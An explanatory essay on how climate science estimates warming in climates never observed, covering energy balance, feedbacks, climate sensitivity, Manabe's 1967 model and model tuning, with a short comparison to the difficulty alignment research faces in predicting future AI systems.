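# How climate science reasons about climates no one has observed, and whether alignment research can do the same

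## The problem of predicting conditions that have never been measured

Climate science is the study of how the Earth's climate system (the atmosphere, oceans, ice, land surface and living things) produces the temperatures, rainfall and winds of a place. An older discipline, climatology, mostly sorted climates into types and computed statistics from weather records. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Science*, the newer field emerged in the second half of the twentieth century along with the digital computer, which let researchers solve equations for the motion of air and water that they could not solve before.

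Climate science matters to the public largely because of its estimates about a future unlike anything in the measured record, such as how far the planet will warm if the amount of carbon dioxide (CO2) in the air doubles. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, have a similar problem because some of the systems that concern them do not exist yet. Whether they can reason as climate scientists do depends on what makes prediction difficult in climate science.

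### Weather and climate, forecasts and projections

Weather is the state of the atmosphere at one place and one moment. *The Philosophy of Climate Science*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of 12 °C and 65% humidity in central London at 2 pm on 1 January 2015. Climate is a distribution of such states, which includes how warm London usually is in January, how much Januaries vary from year to year, and how often the temperature drops below freezing. The historian Edwards (2010), in *A Vast Machine*, calls climate "the history of weather". The classical averaging period is thirty years, according to *Annex I*, a glossary from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research.

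That definition works less well when the climate changes within the thirty years. If a meteorite struck halfway through and chilled the planet, the thirty-year statistics would blend two climates and describe neither (the example comes from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Steady warming causes a milder version of the same problem, since the end of any thirty-year window is warmer than its start. *Confidence, uncertainty and decision-support relevance in climate predictions* (Stainforth, Allen and colleagues, 2007) still treats the climate of a changing planet as a distribution of possible weather, but accepts that nobody could sample it without access to many universes. So scientists partly infer even today's climate.

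Scientists can predict the statistics of the climate in 2080 without predicting the exact sequence of days. People often doubt this because weather forecasts lose their value within a couple of weeks. The atmosphere is chaotic, so tiny differences in its starting state grow until the exact sequence becomes unpredictable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, chaos is an obstacle to predicting a system's precise path but not necessarily its statistics. For example, we can be confident that next July in Madrid will be hotter than January without knowing which July days will be hot.

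A forecast is a statement of what will happen, and normally starts from measurements of the present state. A projection is a statement of what will happen if a given scenario comes about, for instance if CO2 emissions peak in 2040 and then fall. Climate scientists issue projections for later this century because emissions depend on what people decide. Stainforth and colleagues compare this with the risk of drowning, which is low in the shower and higher off a beach with a strong undertow. Swimmers want to know the risk at each place, and don't need a prediction of where they will choose to swim. Projections are harder to check than forecasts, because if the world emits less than the scenario assumed and warms less than projected, the projection may still have been right.

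### Five terms

A *radiative forcing* is a change in the planet's energy budget, measured in watts per square metre, that comes from outside the climate system. Added CO2 causes one by slowing the escape of heat, so the planet warms until it again loses as much heat as it gains. Volcanic eruptions and changes in the sun's output also cause forcings. Human emissions count as external largely by convention, since people are arguably part of the climate system.

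A *feedback* is a response to warming that strengthens or weakens it. When sea ice melts, the darker water beneath absorbs sunlight that the ice would have reflected, and the region warms further. Changes in clouds may strengthen or weaken warming, depending on the clouds' type and location.

*Equilibrium climate sensitivity* (ECS) is the long-run global warming after CO2 has doubled from its pre-industrial level and the oceans have finished warming in response. The *transient climate response* (TCR) is the warming at the time CO2 doubles if it rises by 1% a year, which takes about seventy years. TCR is smaller than ECS because the oceans are still absorbing heat at that point. Scientists cannot measure either number directly because both are defined by idealised experiments. CO2 does not rise by exactly 1% a year, and no one will hold it at double its pre-industrial level for the centuries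 that the deep ocean needs to warm.

*Internal variability* is the set of fluctuations that the climate produces by itself. The best-known example is El Niño, a recurrent warming of the tropical Pacific that raises the global average temperature for a year or so. Such fluctuations can hide a trend or imitate one. Their size is hard to establish because the instrumental record is short and the forcings changed throughout it, so researchers often estimate it from long model simulations in which outside conditions stay fixed. This carries some risk of circularity, since the standard for deciding whether an observed change is more than chance then depends partly on the models.

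### How far the coming climate lies outside the record

The most recent figures come from *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026), an annual update that follows the IPCC's methods. It estimates that human-caused warming reached 1.37 °C above the 1850–1900 average in 2025, with a likely range of 1.1 to 1.7 °C, and is increasing at 0.27 °C per decade. Natural influences and internal variability push the actual temperature in any one year above or below the human-caused level. It was 0.15 °C above in 2024 and 0.06 °C below in 2022.

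Their second figure concerns the Earth's energy imbalance, the difference between the energy the planet absorbs from the sun and the energy it sends back to space. In a stable climate, this would average near zero over a few decades. Forster and colleagues estimate 0.40 watts per square metre for 1976–1995 and 1.04 for 2006–2025. The earlier estimate is much less certain, and its range just includes zero. A positive imbalance means the planet has not finished responding to existing forcing, so the surface would keep warming even if greenhouse gases and the other forcings stayed at today's levels.

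The warmest year that thermometers have recorded is 2024, at about 1.5 °C above the same baseline. If the present rate of 0.27 °C per decade continued to 2100, human-caused warming would reach roughly 3.4 °C, more than twice anything in the instrumental record. This figure is simple arithmetic, not a projection. The concentration of CO2 was 425.6 parts per million in 2025, against about 280 before industrialisation. The doubling used to define ECS would bring it to about 560 parts per million, well above any level at which people have taken weather measurements. The planet was warmer in the distant past, but there were no instruments then, and the continents and ice sheets differed from today's.

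Predictions far outside the measured record may be less reliable because the climate may not keep changing in proportion to the forces that warm it. A model calibrated on a world with an ice-covered Arctic Ocean might perform badly once the ice has gone and other processes take over. Stainforth and colleagues call the future climate a "never before experienced state" of the system, so they treat predicting it as extrapolation, which means extending a pattern past the data that support it.

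### One planet and no control group

In most sciences, researchers would address this problem with an experiment. A medical researcher who wants to know what a drug does gives it to some patients, withholds it from others and compares the groups. Climate scientists have only one Earth, and humans are already changing its climate. "You can't study global systems experimentally; they are too huge and complex," Edwards writes. An Earth without human influence exists only in computer simulations, such as the "historicalNat" scenario, the subject of the Places Journal essay *Control Earth*.

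This problem affects claims about the present as well as the future. Thermometers measure total warming, but estimating the human-caused part, the 1.37 °C above, requires a comparison with a world without human influence, which no one can observe. Forster and colleagues estimate it with three methods, all of which start from observed temperatures. One combines them with estimates of the forcings, and the other two combine them with climate-model simulations. The forcing-based method and one of the model-based methods agree closely on the rate of warming. The other model-based method gives a higher rate, and the published range covers all three.

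Another difficulty is that scientists stop using a climate model long before its long-range projections can be checked. In 2009 the United Kingdom Climate Impacts Programme released projections for areas 25 km across. One of them, an example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gave a probability of 0.5 that summer rainfall in central London would fall by 20–30% by 2080 under a medium emissions scenario. A new set of projections replaced it about ten years later, some sixty years before 2080. Modelling centres everywhere work this way for good reason, since nobody wants to keep using an inferior model just to see how its projections turn out.

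Even in 2080, observations will only weakly test the probability of 0.5. London will have had one series of summers, under whatever emissions people actually produced, and a single outcome cannot show whether 0.5 was right. A weather forecaster who has given a 50% chance of rain on several hundred days can check whether about half of them were wet.

### What weather forecasters have that climate scientists lack

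Climate models and weather models share much of their physics and many of their numerical techniques, and the first models of the global atmosphere were inspired by early weather-forecasting models. But as Simpson, Shaw and colleagues (2025) explain in *Confronting Earth System Model trends with observations*, weather forecasters can repeatedly and quickly test their models against observations and fix shortcomings, and their forecasts have clearly improved over recent decades as a result. Climate modellers need years or decades of observations before they can evaluate a projected trend. Simpson and colleagues add that climate modellers have therefore relied more on understanding and testing the individual physical processes in their models.

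Weather forecasters get new observations every day that played no part in building their models, and they add these to a large archive of earlier forecasts and outcomes. Tomorrow's weather will not repeat any past day exactly, but it will usually fall among states that the archive covers, which is why Stainforth and colleagues regard weather forecasting as closer to interpolation. Climate scientists also have records of the past, but they used them while developing their models, so a model's good match with the records is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

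In *Distinguishing Uncertainty, Diversity and Insight*, a talk to climate researchers, the statistician Smith (2012) generalized this contrast to "weather-like" and "climate-like" tasks. In a weather-like task, a model stays in use for much longer than the lead time of its forecasts, and there is a large archive of past forecasts and their outcomes. In a climate-like task, the lead time far exceeds the life of the model and may exceed the researcher's career, the archive is tiny or empty, and past observations may be a poor guide to what is likely.

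Smith illustrates the problem with golf balls dropped down a board studded with nails. The golf balls stand for runs of a model, started from slightly different positions, and their spread at the bottom is a good guide to where the next golf ball might land. A red rubber ball, which bounces differently, stands for reality. In weather-like prediction, the red ball comes down every day, so a forecaster can gradually learn how its landings differ from those of the golf balls. Climate-like prediction has no such series of landings to learn from, and running the model more times only gives a better picture of how the model behaves.

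Stainforth and colleagues concluded in 2007 that, for many variables and regions, nobody can meaningfully calibrate a complex climate model as a predictive tool, and that turning its output into probabilities for the real world misleads users. They were less critical of projections of global average temperature, for which much simpler methods based on the planet's energy balance give consistent results. The problem has since eased somewhat. Simpson and colleagues point out that satellite records now run to more than 45 years and that the human-caused signal stands out clearly in many parts of the climate system, so scientists can now properly compare modelled trends with observed ones. But those comparisons still come from a world with at most about 1.5 °C of warming, so projections for 3 °C still require extrapolation, though over a shorter range.

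### A second field with the same difficulty

Alignment research tries to make AI systems, including ones more capable than today's, pursue what their developers and users intend. Researchers can question an existing model, retrain it on altered data, inspect its internal computations and run the same test a thousand times, none of which climate scientists can do with the Earth. They cannot do this with systems that do not exist yet. Before building a system that outperforms the people who oversee it, a developer would like to know whether it will still act as intended once it is able to do otherwise. The answer affects whether to build the system at all, and if the first real evidence arrives only after the system is in use, it may be too late to help. Researchers therefore have to draw conclusions about future systems from present ones, including small models they deliberately train to misbehave,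 and the present systems may differ from future ones in ways that make those conclusions wrong.

Smith thought the distinction between weather-like and climate-like tasks was useful well outside the Earth sciences, and this part of alignment research appears to be climate-like. There is no archive of predictions and outcomes for AI systems more capable than any yet built, and today's models may be a poor guide to their successors. Climate scientists have worked under comparable handicaps for decades, and governments plan around the ranges they publish. But climate scientists had well-tested physics, a record of measurements, traces of past climates, and many models to compare. It is unclear whether alignment researchers have anything that serves the same purposes, so another field that cannot test its predictions in advance may be a closer analogue than climate science.

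## What physical theory settles before any simulation is run

Much of the physics behind climate projections also applies outside climate science. Energy is conserved everywhere, warmer bodies radiate more heat, and a CO2 molecule absorbs the same wavelengths in a laboratory as in the atmosphere. None of this depends on today's climate, so scientists can apply it to a climate that no one has measured. From this physics, they can roughly estimate that doubling CO2 warms the planet by about 2°C. Refining that to the usual estimate of about 3°C takes observation and detailed simulation, and most of the uncertainty enters at that stage.

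### The energy balance equation

The calculation starts from an equation for the energy budget of the whole planet:

N = F − λT

- N is the Earth's energy imbalance in watts per square metre (W/m²). It is positive when the planet is gaining heat.
- F is the radiative forcing, also in W/m². It is positive when it warms the planet.
- T is the rise in global average surface temperature since the forcing began, in K.
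- λ (lambda) is the feedback parameter, the extra energy that the planet loses to space for each kelvin of warming, in W/m² per K.

With these signs, λ is positive in a stable climate, because a warmer planet sheds more heat, which limits the warming. Feedbacks that amplify warming make λ smaller. Papers differ in their choice of signs, but the physics is the same. Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020), in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, write N = F + λT and make λ negative. Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues (2021), in *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity*, a chapter of the latest IPCC assessment, use the same signs but write α instead of λ, and note that the field has no standard convention.

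Suppose CO2 doubled overnight, the resulting forcing F was 4 W/m², and λ was 1.3. At first T is zero, so N is 4 and the planet gains heat quickly. After 1 K of warming N is down to 2.7, and at about 3.1 K it reaches zero and the warming stops. Setting N to zero gives T = F/λ. For doubled CO2, this T is the equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS), so the ECS depends only on the forcing from a doubling and λ.

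The equation is an approximation. It leaves out internal variability, which makes N fluctuate from year to year, and it represents heat loss as increasing linearly with temperature.

### The forcing from doubled CO2

Since the late 1990s climate scientists have commonly used this formula for the forcing from CO2:

F = 5.35 × ln(C/C₀)

Here C is the concentration of CO2, C₀ is the starting concentration and ln is the natural logarithm. For a doubling, ln 2 is 0.693 and F is 3.7 W/m². Because of the logarithm, each doubling adds the same forcing, whether from 280 to 560 parts per million or from 560 to 1,120, and earlier additions of CO2 add more forcing than later ones of the same size. The rise from 280 to 425.6 parts per million is 52% of the way to a doubling, but it has produced about 60% of a doubling's forcing.

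The logarithm comes from the way CO2 absorbs infrared radiation. The absorption band that matters most for climate is centred near 15 micrometres, close to the wavelengths at which the Earth gives off most of its heat, and absorption falls off roughly exponentially on both sides. The air is already opaque at the centre of the band, so adding CO2 mainly widens the opaque part, by about the same amount with each doubling. At the newly opaque wavelengths, heat reaches space from cold air high up instead of from the warm surface, so less of it escapes. Wordsworth, Seeley and Shine (2024), in *Fermi Resonance and the Quantum Mechanical Basis of Global Warming*, trace the shape of the band to quantum mechanics, in particular to the coincidence that one of the molecule's vibrations has almost twice the frequency of another.

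Recent assessments use a forcing closer to 4 W/m² because they count more of what happens before the surface warms. Sherwood and colleagues add up three parts:

- 2.9 W/m² is the immediate effect of the CO2.
- 0.9 W/m² comes from the stratosphere, the layer from roughly 15 to 50 km up, which cools within a few months and then sends less heat to space.
- 0.2 W/m² comes from other quick adjustments, such as a loss of low and middle-level cloud.

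The total is 4.0, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The older figure of 3.7 covers only the first two parts. Those two parts come to 3.8 in a newer calculation that includes CO2's absorption of sunlight. The IPCC chapter's total is 3.93.

The forcing from a doubling of CO2 is much better known than λ. According to Sherwood and colleagues, errors in the laboratory data on absorption contribute less than 1% to the uncertainty. The first two parts together are uncertain by about 10%, mainly because of the radiation calculations and the temperatures and clouds used in them. Only the last 0.2 depends on global climate models.

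### From 1.2 K to 3 K

The largest part of λ is the Planck feedback, the extra heat that a planet radiates only because it is warmer. Thermal radiation increases with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so a 1% rise in temperature gives about 4% more radiation. The Earth sends about 239 W/m² of heat to space, and its surface averages about 288 K. One kelvin of warming is 0.35% of that temperature, which raises the emission by 1.4%, or 3.3 W/m². More detailed calculations give 3.2 W/m². With no other feedbacks, doubling CO2 would warm the planet by 4.0/3.2, or 1.25 K. The older forcing estimate of 3.7 W/m² gives 1.16 K, and textbooks usually quote about 1.2 K.

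Adding the other feedbacks one at a time, with the values that Sherwood and colleagues assessed (± one standard deviation), gives:

| Process | Effect on λ (W/m² per K) | λ so far | Warming from doubled CO2 | Main basis for the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planck feedback | +3.20 ± 0.10 | 3.20 | 1.25 K | Radiation physics |
| Water vapour and lapse rate | −1.15 ± 0.15 | 2.05 | 1.95 K | Thermodynamics, observation, global models |
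| Snow and ice | −0.30 ± 0.15 | 1.75 | 2.3 K | Observation, global models |
| Clouds | −0.45 ± 0.33 | 1.30 | 3.1 K | Observation, detailed simulation, global models |

Water vapour is a greenhouse gas, and by basic thermodynamics the maximum amount that air can hold rises by about 7% per kelvin near the surface. This does not guarantee that warmer air will hold more vapour, but observations of the seasons, year-to-year changes and longer trends all show that relative humidity (the amount of vapour in the air as a share of that maximum) changes little as temperature changes. The amount of vapour therefore rises with the maximum.

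The lapse rate is the rate at which air gets colder with height. In the tropics the upper air warms more than the surface, which helps the planet shed heat. Near the poles the surface warms most, which has the opposite effect. Researchers usually combine the effects of the lapse rate and water vapour because errors in the two tend to cancel, so their sum is better known than either part. Published estimates of the sum still range from 0.9 to 1.4 watts per square metre per degree of warming.

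The value for snow and ice relies on agreement between models and satellite observations of how reflectivity varies with temperature from year to year. The sea ice lost between 1979 and 2008 suggests a stronger feedback, but many models lack some of the Arctic summer clouds that would weaken it. Sherwood and colleagues therefore doubled the uncertainty they had calculated, so the ± 0.15 is partly a judgment. Their best estimate is zero for the feedbacks from changes in the stratosphere and in atmospheric composition, such as ozone and dust, but uncertainty about both widens the error in λ.

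Strictly, 3.1 K is an "effective" sensitivity, based on how the climate behaves in the first 150 years after a large rise in CO2. Much longer simulations put the true ECS about 6% higher on average. The IPCC chapter's λ of 1.16, which comes from the same kind of reasoning, would make the ECS about 3.4 K. The chapter's best estimate of 3 K also draws on historical warming and past climates.

### How much depends on clouds

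Clouds cool the planet by reflecting sunlight and warm it by trapping heat. In the IPCC chapter, Forster and colleagues estimate that today's clouds reflect 47 W/m² of sunlight that Earth would otherwise absorb and trap 28 W/m² of heat. A 1% change in this reflected sunlight is about 0.5 W/m², roughly the size of the total cloud feedback for one kelvin of warming.

The 0.45 in the table is a sum over several kinds of cloud, which scientists understand to very different degrees, with high clouds understood best. Tropical storms carry air up only as far as water vapour can radiate heat away efficiently, and that level rises in a warmer atmosphere. The cloud tops rise with it and stay at about the same temperature, so they send little extra heat to space as the surface warms. Sherwood and colleagues put this effect at 0.20 ± 0.10.

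Low clouds over tropical oceans contribute another 0.25 ± 0.16, because warming reduces their cover and exposes dark water. That value comes from satellite observations and from simulations with grid points about 10 metres apart, which is fine enough to capture the turbulence inside clouds. The spreading tops of tropical storm clouds may shrink as the climate warms and let more heat escape, which would offset some of the warming. The estimate for this effect is −0.20 ± 0.20, so it could be negligible.

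Small changes in the total feedback have a large effect on the predicted warming. If the cloud feedback is one standard deviation higher, at 0.78, λ falls to 0.97 and doubled CO2 warms the planet by 4.1 K. If it is one standard deviation lower, at 0.12, the warming is 2.5 K. An error of the same size adds 1.0 K in one direction and removes only 0.6 K in the other, because λ is in the denominator of F/λ. This asymmetry is a large part of why high values of ECS have been harder to rule out than low ones.

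The other feedbacks make uncertainty about clouds matter more. On a planet with only the Planck feedback, an extra 0.33 from clouds would raise the warming by 0.14 K. On the real Earth, where water vapour and ice lower λ, it would raise the warming seven times as much. Clouds account for more than half of the variance in Sherwood and colleagues' estimate of λ.

### What carries over to a different climate

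Conservation of energy, the laws of thermal radiation, the absorption spectrum of CO2 and the limit on how much water vapour air can hold are the same in any climate, but the values of F and λ also depend on the state of the planet.

The forcing from CO2 depends on the temperature contrast between the surface and the stratosphere, so doubling CO2 produces less forcing on a colder planet. *Stratospheric Temperature Adjustment Damps the State Dependence of CO2 Radiative Forcing* (He and Huang, 2026) finds that the stratosphere's contribution shrinks as CO2 rises, which partly offsets the change in the direct effect. The forcing rises slightly faster than the logarithm of CO2 concentration.

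The snow and ice feedback weakens as the ice retreats and disappears once the ice is gone. Cloud feedbacks are less predictable, and Sherwood and colleagues allow that they could change suddenly once an ice sheet disappears. λ also depends on where the warming occurs, because warming in different parts of the ocean affects clouds differently. From such evidence, the IPCC chapter concludes that λ gets smaller as the planet warms, so a straight-line extrapolation from today would underestimate the warming at high levels of CO2.

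If relative humidity stays constant, the heat that the planet sends to space rises almost linearly with surface temperature, rather than with its fourth power. The sum of the Planck and water vapour terms, which makes up most of the feedback parameter λ, can therefore stay fairly constant over a wide range of temperatures.

### A prediction from 1967

Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald made the first credible estimate of the ECS in 1967, and Manabe received a share of the 2021 Nobel Prize in Physics largely for this line of work. They used a computer, but their model was a single column of air that represented the global average, with no winds, oceans or continents. In *Manabe's Radiative–Convective Equilibrium*, Jeevanjee, Held and Ramaswamy (2022) identify three ingredients in the model that earlier researchers had used separately but never together.

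The model included a realistic treatment of how water vapour, CO2 and ozone absorb and emit radiation at different wavelengths. It also included convection, the mixing that carries heat upwards from the ground. Whenever the air in the column cooled with height by more than 6.5 K per kilometre, the model reset it to that rate. This tied the surface to the troposphere, the lowest 10–15 km of the atmosphere, so that the two warmed together by an amount determined by the energy balance at the top of the atmosphere. Several earlier researchers had worked from the energy balance at the surface and neglected convection, which led to unreliable answers.

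The third ingredient was constant relative humidity. Manabe and Wetherald pointed out that relative humidity changes little between summer and winter, despite the large change in temperature. With this assumption, doubled CO2 warmed the surface by about 2 K under average cloud cover, roughly twice as much as when they held the amount of water vapour constant. Under clear skies the figure was close to 3 K. Jeevanjee and colleagues caution that this clear-sky figure matches today's best estimate partly by luck. The model had no cloud or ice feedback, and errors in its radiation calculations, which Manabe later corrected, happened to offset the missing feedbacks.

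The more surprising result was in the stratosphere, which cooled as the surface warmed. There is almost no convection there, so the temperature depends on a balance between heating by ozone, which absorbs ultraviolet sunlight, and cooling by CO2, which radiates heat to space. Added CO2 helps the thin air radiate heat while the heating by ozone stays about the same, so the air cools until the two balance again.

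If a brighter sun were warming the planet, ozone would absorb more ultraviolet light and the stratosphere would warm too. Warming below a cooling stratosphere therefore distinguishes CO2 from the sun as a cause. Manabe and Wetherald predicted this pattern more than ten years before satellites could track it. The stratosphere has cooled by about 2 K since the mid-1980s, more than ten times what would have happened without human CO2 emissions, according to Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory's *A New Study Explains How Carbon Dioxide Cools the Upper Atmosphere*.

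The clearest signal in that record comes from the upper stratosphere, where ozone loss matters less and the predicted cooling is largest. In the lower stratosphere, ozone loss from pollution also caused cooling, which for years obscured the effect of CO2 (Jeevanjee, 2026, *Stratospheric cooling explained*). The upper-stratosphere measurements are the kind of evidence climate science usually lacks, since nobody could have adjusted the 1967 model to fit them before they existed.

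Models agreed that doubling CO2 cools the top of the stratosphere by about 8 K and its base hardly at all, but nobody had derived those figures until *Stratospheric cooling and amplification of radiative forcing with rising carbon dioxide* (Cohen, Pincus and Polvani, 2026). Air at a given height radiates well to space only at wavelengths where it is neither too opaque nor too transparent. Near the top of the stratosphere, doubling CO2 widens that range of wavelengths by roughly a third. If CO2 were the only gas radiating there, the air would have to cool by about 20 K to offset the extra emission. But ozone and water vapour also radiate less as the air cools, which provides more than half of the offset, so the air cools by only about 8 K.

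Their derivation also shows that adding a greenhouse gas does not necessarily cool the stratosphere. A gas with a different absorption spectrum from CO2's could warm parts of it. The prediction of cooling depended on the measured properties of CO2, which Manabe and Wetherald had included.

### What theory leaves open

Clouds are the largest gap in what theory can settle. Thermodynamics explains why high clouds rise as the climate warms, but no comparable argument predicts how much area storm clouds will cover or how thick low clouds over the oceans will be. Both depend on air motions that range from metres to thousands of kilometres across, and global models have to replace the smaller ones with simplified formulas.

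The energy balance equation also has only one temperature for the whole planet. It cannot show whether Spain will get drier or where storms will go, because those depend on winds and ocean currents that move heat and water around without changing the global total much. Even full climate models can get such regional changes wrong. Simpson and colleagues report that models match the long-term rise in global temperature, but in most of their simulations the temperature contrast across the tropical Pacific weakens, while the observed contrast has strengthened. Models have also missed the strengthening of the winter jet stream over the North Atlantic since 1951.

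Abrupt shifts are a third gap. With a constant λ, temperature always rises smoothly with forcing, so the equation rules out sudden jumps by assumption. If amplifying feedbacks grew until λ reached zero, F/λ would have no finite value and the climate would move to a quite different state. The equation does not show whether such a global threshold exists or at what temperature. A single ice sheet or ocean current could also collapse while the global λ barely changed. The standard ECS leaves out some slow responses, including the melting of ice sheets over thousands of years and any CO2 that warming soils release, so the eventual warming from given emissions could be larger than the ECS suggests.

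## How a climate model is built, tuned and run under different scenarios

To calculate the winds, rainfall and regional temperatures that the energy balance equation leaves out, climate scientists divide the atmosphere and ocean into boxes and work out how air, water and heat move between them. The equations for this movement come from established physics. For processes inside a box, such as the growth of a single cloud, they use approximate formulas containing numbers that nobody can measure directly. Modellers adjust those numbers until the simulated climate resembles the real one.

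### The grid and the time step

*Confirmation and Climate Models* (Lloyd and Parker, 2009) describes a typical global model as having boxes 100–300 km wide, stacked 10–26 deep. *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning* (Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues, 2017) gives a range of 25–300 km for the width in newer models. Covering the Earth with boxes 100 km wide takes about 51,000 columns, and 26 layers bring the total to 1.3 million boxes for the atmosphere alone.

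For each box of air, the computer stores the temperature, pressure, humidity and wind. Ocean boxes have salinity in place of humidity. The equations linking these quantities express Newton's laws of motion, applied to a fluid on a rotating sphere, and the conservation of mass, energy and water. Nobody can solve them exactly, so the computer moves forward in short time steps. At each step it uses the current values in a box and its neighbours to calculate how fast each value is changing, then updates it.

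The time steps have to be short because a jet-stream wind of 100 metres per second crosses a 100 km box in about 17 minutes. With a much longer step, air would jump over whole boxes, and in many numerical schemes the errors would grow until the simulation failed. At 15 minutes per step, a century takes about 3.5 million steps. Halving the width of the boxes gives four times as many columns and requires steps half as long, so the simulation takes about eight times as much computation. Modelling centres therefore choose between finer grids, more detailed processes, and longer or more numerous simulations.

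To start a simulation, modellers supply an initial state and a list of forcings, such as greenhouse gases, sunlight, volcanic particles and air pollution. The output is a record of variables such as temperature, rainfall and wind for every box over time. Modellers find the ECS by doubling the CO2 and seeing how much the simulated planet warms, rather than entering a value for it.

### What happens inside a box

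A cloud may be 1 km across, so a box 100 km wide can hold hundreds of clouds or none. A *parameterisation* is a simplified formula that estimates the combined effect of such small processes from the average conditions in the box. For cloud cover, one widely used formula is:

C = 1 − √((1 − H) / (1 − H₀))

C is the fraction of the box that cloud covers, H is the average relative humidity in the box, and H₀ is a threshold below which there is no cloud. Because some parts of a box are damper than others, the formula has cloud forming in places before the average humidity reaches 100%. If H is 0.9 and H₀ is 0.8, cloud covers 29% of the box.

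Another part of the program uses this fraction to calculate how much sunlight the cloud reflects and how much heat it traps. That gives a rate of heating or cooling for each layer of air. This heating or cooling changes the temperature at the next step, which changes the relative humidity and therefore the cloud cover. The cloud feedback in a simulation comes from millions of repetitions of this loop.

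The weak point is H₀, because it depends on how unevenly moisture is spread within a box, which varies with location and box size. If H₀ were 0.7 instead of 0.8, the same air would have 42% cloud cover instead of 29%.

Other parameterisations describe the process in more detail. For the tall clouds that form when warm air rises, many models calculate the path of an imaginary plume. The formula takes the temperature and humidity at each height in a column and computes how far the plume rises, how much surrounding air it mixes in and how much water condenses. It then returns the rainfall and the heating and drying of each layer. Some models use one average plume per column and others use a set of plumes. The rate of mixing matters a great deal but has no direct counterpart in observations, because real clouds are not average plumes. Researchers estimate it from simulations that cover small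 areas in enough detail to show individual clouds, and some now use machine learning to derive whole parameterisations from such simulations.

Models also need parameterisations for turbulence near the ground, mixing in the ocean, the drag of mountains on the wind, and soil and vegetation. There are several defensible ways to represent most of these processes, so models that solve the same equations of motion can produce different climates.

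### Tuning

*Tuning* means choosing parameter values that bring a model's output close to selected observations. The most important target is the energy budget at the top of the atmosphere. Averaged over the globe, the planet absorbs about 240 of the 340 W/m² of sunlight that reaches it, and in a steady climate it loses the same amount as heat. Hourdin and colleagues report that an error of 1 W/m² typically shifts a model's global temperature by 0.5–1.5 K, so an error of 3 W/m² could make the simulated pre-industrial world several degrees too hot.

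Modellers mostly correct such errors by adjusting the model's clouds, whose net cooling effect of about 20 W/m² is uncertain by several W/m². A change of only 5% in that effect shifts the energy budget by 1 W/m².

Modellers often tune the speed at which ice crystals fall. If the crystals fall faster, there is less ice cloud, so the planet absorbs more sunlight but also loses more heat. Modellers vary the speed until the absorbed sunlight and the lost heat are both close to 240 W/m². The fall speed is one of eight cloud parameters that Mauritsen's team often used to tune ECHAM, an atmospheric model from the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Hamburg. Others control how quickly cloud water turns to rain and how much outside air mixes into rising plumes.

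Modellers usually tune a model in stages. They may start with one parameterisation in a single column of air. They then tune the whole atmosphere, with the sea surface held at observed temperatures. Finally, they connect the atmosphere to the ocean and check that the global temperature settles near the real one.

In 2014 Hourdin and colleagues surveyed modelling centres, and 23 replied. All but one adjusted parameters to achieve properties such as a balanced energy budget. The budget at the top of the atmosphere was a decisive target for 70% of the centres. The next most common decisive target was global surface temperature, at 26%. The centres most often adjusted parameters for the formation of cloud droplets and crystals (65% of centres), convection (52%) and cloud cover (52%).

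Modellers had rarely publicised any of this. The fifth phase of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which centres around the world run the same experiments, did not require them to document their tuning. Hourdin and colleagues suggest that modellers kept quiet because they saw tuning as tinkering that did not belong in scientific papers, and perhaps because some feared giving arguments to people who reject climate projections.

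Besides estimating uncertain numbers, tuning partly compensates for errors elsewhere in the model. The energy budget has to be right to within a few tenths of a W/m², but many models save computer time by not recalculating radiation at every step, and that shortcut alone can cause an error of several W/m². A better cloud formula can therefore make a model's results worse, because the old formula was cancelling another error. Many models also produce two bands of heavy rain over the tropical Pacific, one on each side of the equator, and no amount of tuning removes the extra band. Such failures are useful because they indicate that a formula itself is wrong.

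### Tuning to the warming of the twentieth century

The most disputed target is the warming that has already happened. While the planet is still warming, its temperature rise is roughly:

T = F / (λ + κ)

F is the forcing and λ the feedback parameter, as before. κ (kappa) is the rate at which the deep ocean takes up heat for each degree of surface warming. Models differ widely in λ and κ. They also differ in F, mainly because of aerosols, the fine particles in polluted air that reflect sunlight and brighten clouds. Aerosols have offset part of the warming from greenhouse gases, but nobody knows exactly how much.

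A model can therefore match past warming for the wrong reasons. Suppose two models both have a κ of 0.7. The first has a λ of 1.3 and a past forcing of 1.7 W/m², which gives 0.85 K of warming. The second has a λ of 0.8, so it is much more sensitive, but stronger cooling from aerosols reduces its forcing to 1.28 W/m², and it also warms by 0.85 K. With a forcing of 4 W/m² from doubled CO2, the ECS is 3.1 K in the first model and 5 K in the second. If greenhouse gases later raise the forcing to 5 W/m² in both, the warming will be 2.5 K in the first and 3.3 K in the second.

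In 2007 the climate scientist Jeffrey Kiehl found this kind of trade-off in a set of real models, where the more sensitive ones tended to have weaker forcing. The pattern could mean that some groups had tuned their models to past warming, perhaps without intending to. A group might, for example, stop adjusting a sensitive parameter once the match looked good. The pattern was less clear in the next generation of models.

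A model from the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory in the United States shows how much freedom developers have. It warmed too little over the twentieth century because aerosols strongly affected its clouds. After finishing the model, its developers found that they could get more realistic warming by letting cloud droplets turn to rain at a smaller size. But that size was smaller than observations support, so the change would have made the model's cloud physics less realistic while bringing it closer to the temperature record.

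Modellers disagree about whether to use past warming in this way. In the 2014 survey, 35% of respondents rated it as very important or decisive in developing their models, while 30% would not consider it at all. The choice affects how strongly a model's match with the temperature record supports the model.

### Why projections differ

Projections of the same quantity differ for three main reasons, and researchers measure each with a different *ensemble*, or set of simulations.

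| Source of spread | What researchers vary | What they keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Internal variability | The starting state, by a tiny amount | Model and scenario |
| Model uncertainty | The model, or the parameter values within one model | Scenario |
| Scenario | Future emissions and land use | Model |

Internal variability changes a century's global warming by only about 0.1 K in either direction, according to Hourdin and colleagues. It matters much more for a single region, for the next ten years, or when two scenarios are close together. For CMIP's current, seventh phase, the organisers ask centres to run each scenario at least five times if they can, and suggest prioritising the low-emission scenarios, whose results may differ by less than 0.3 °C.

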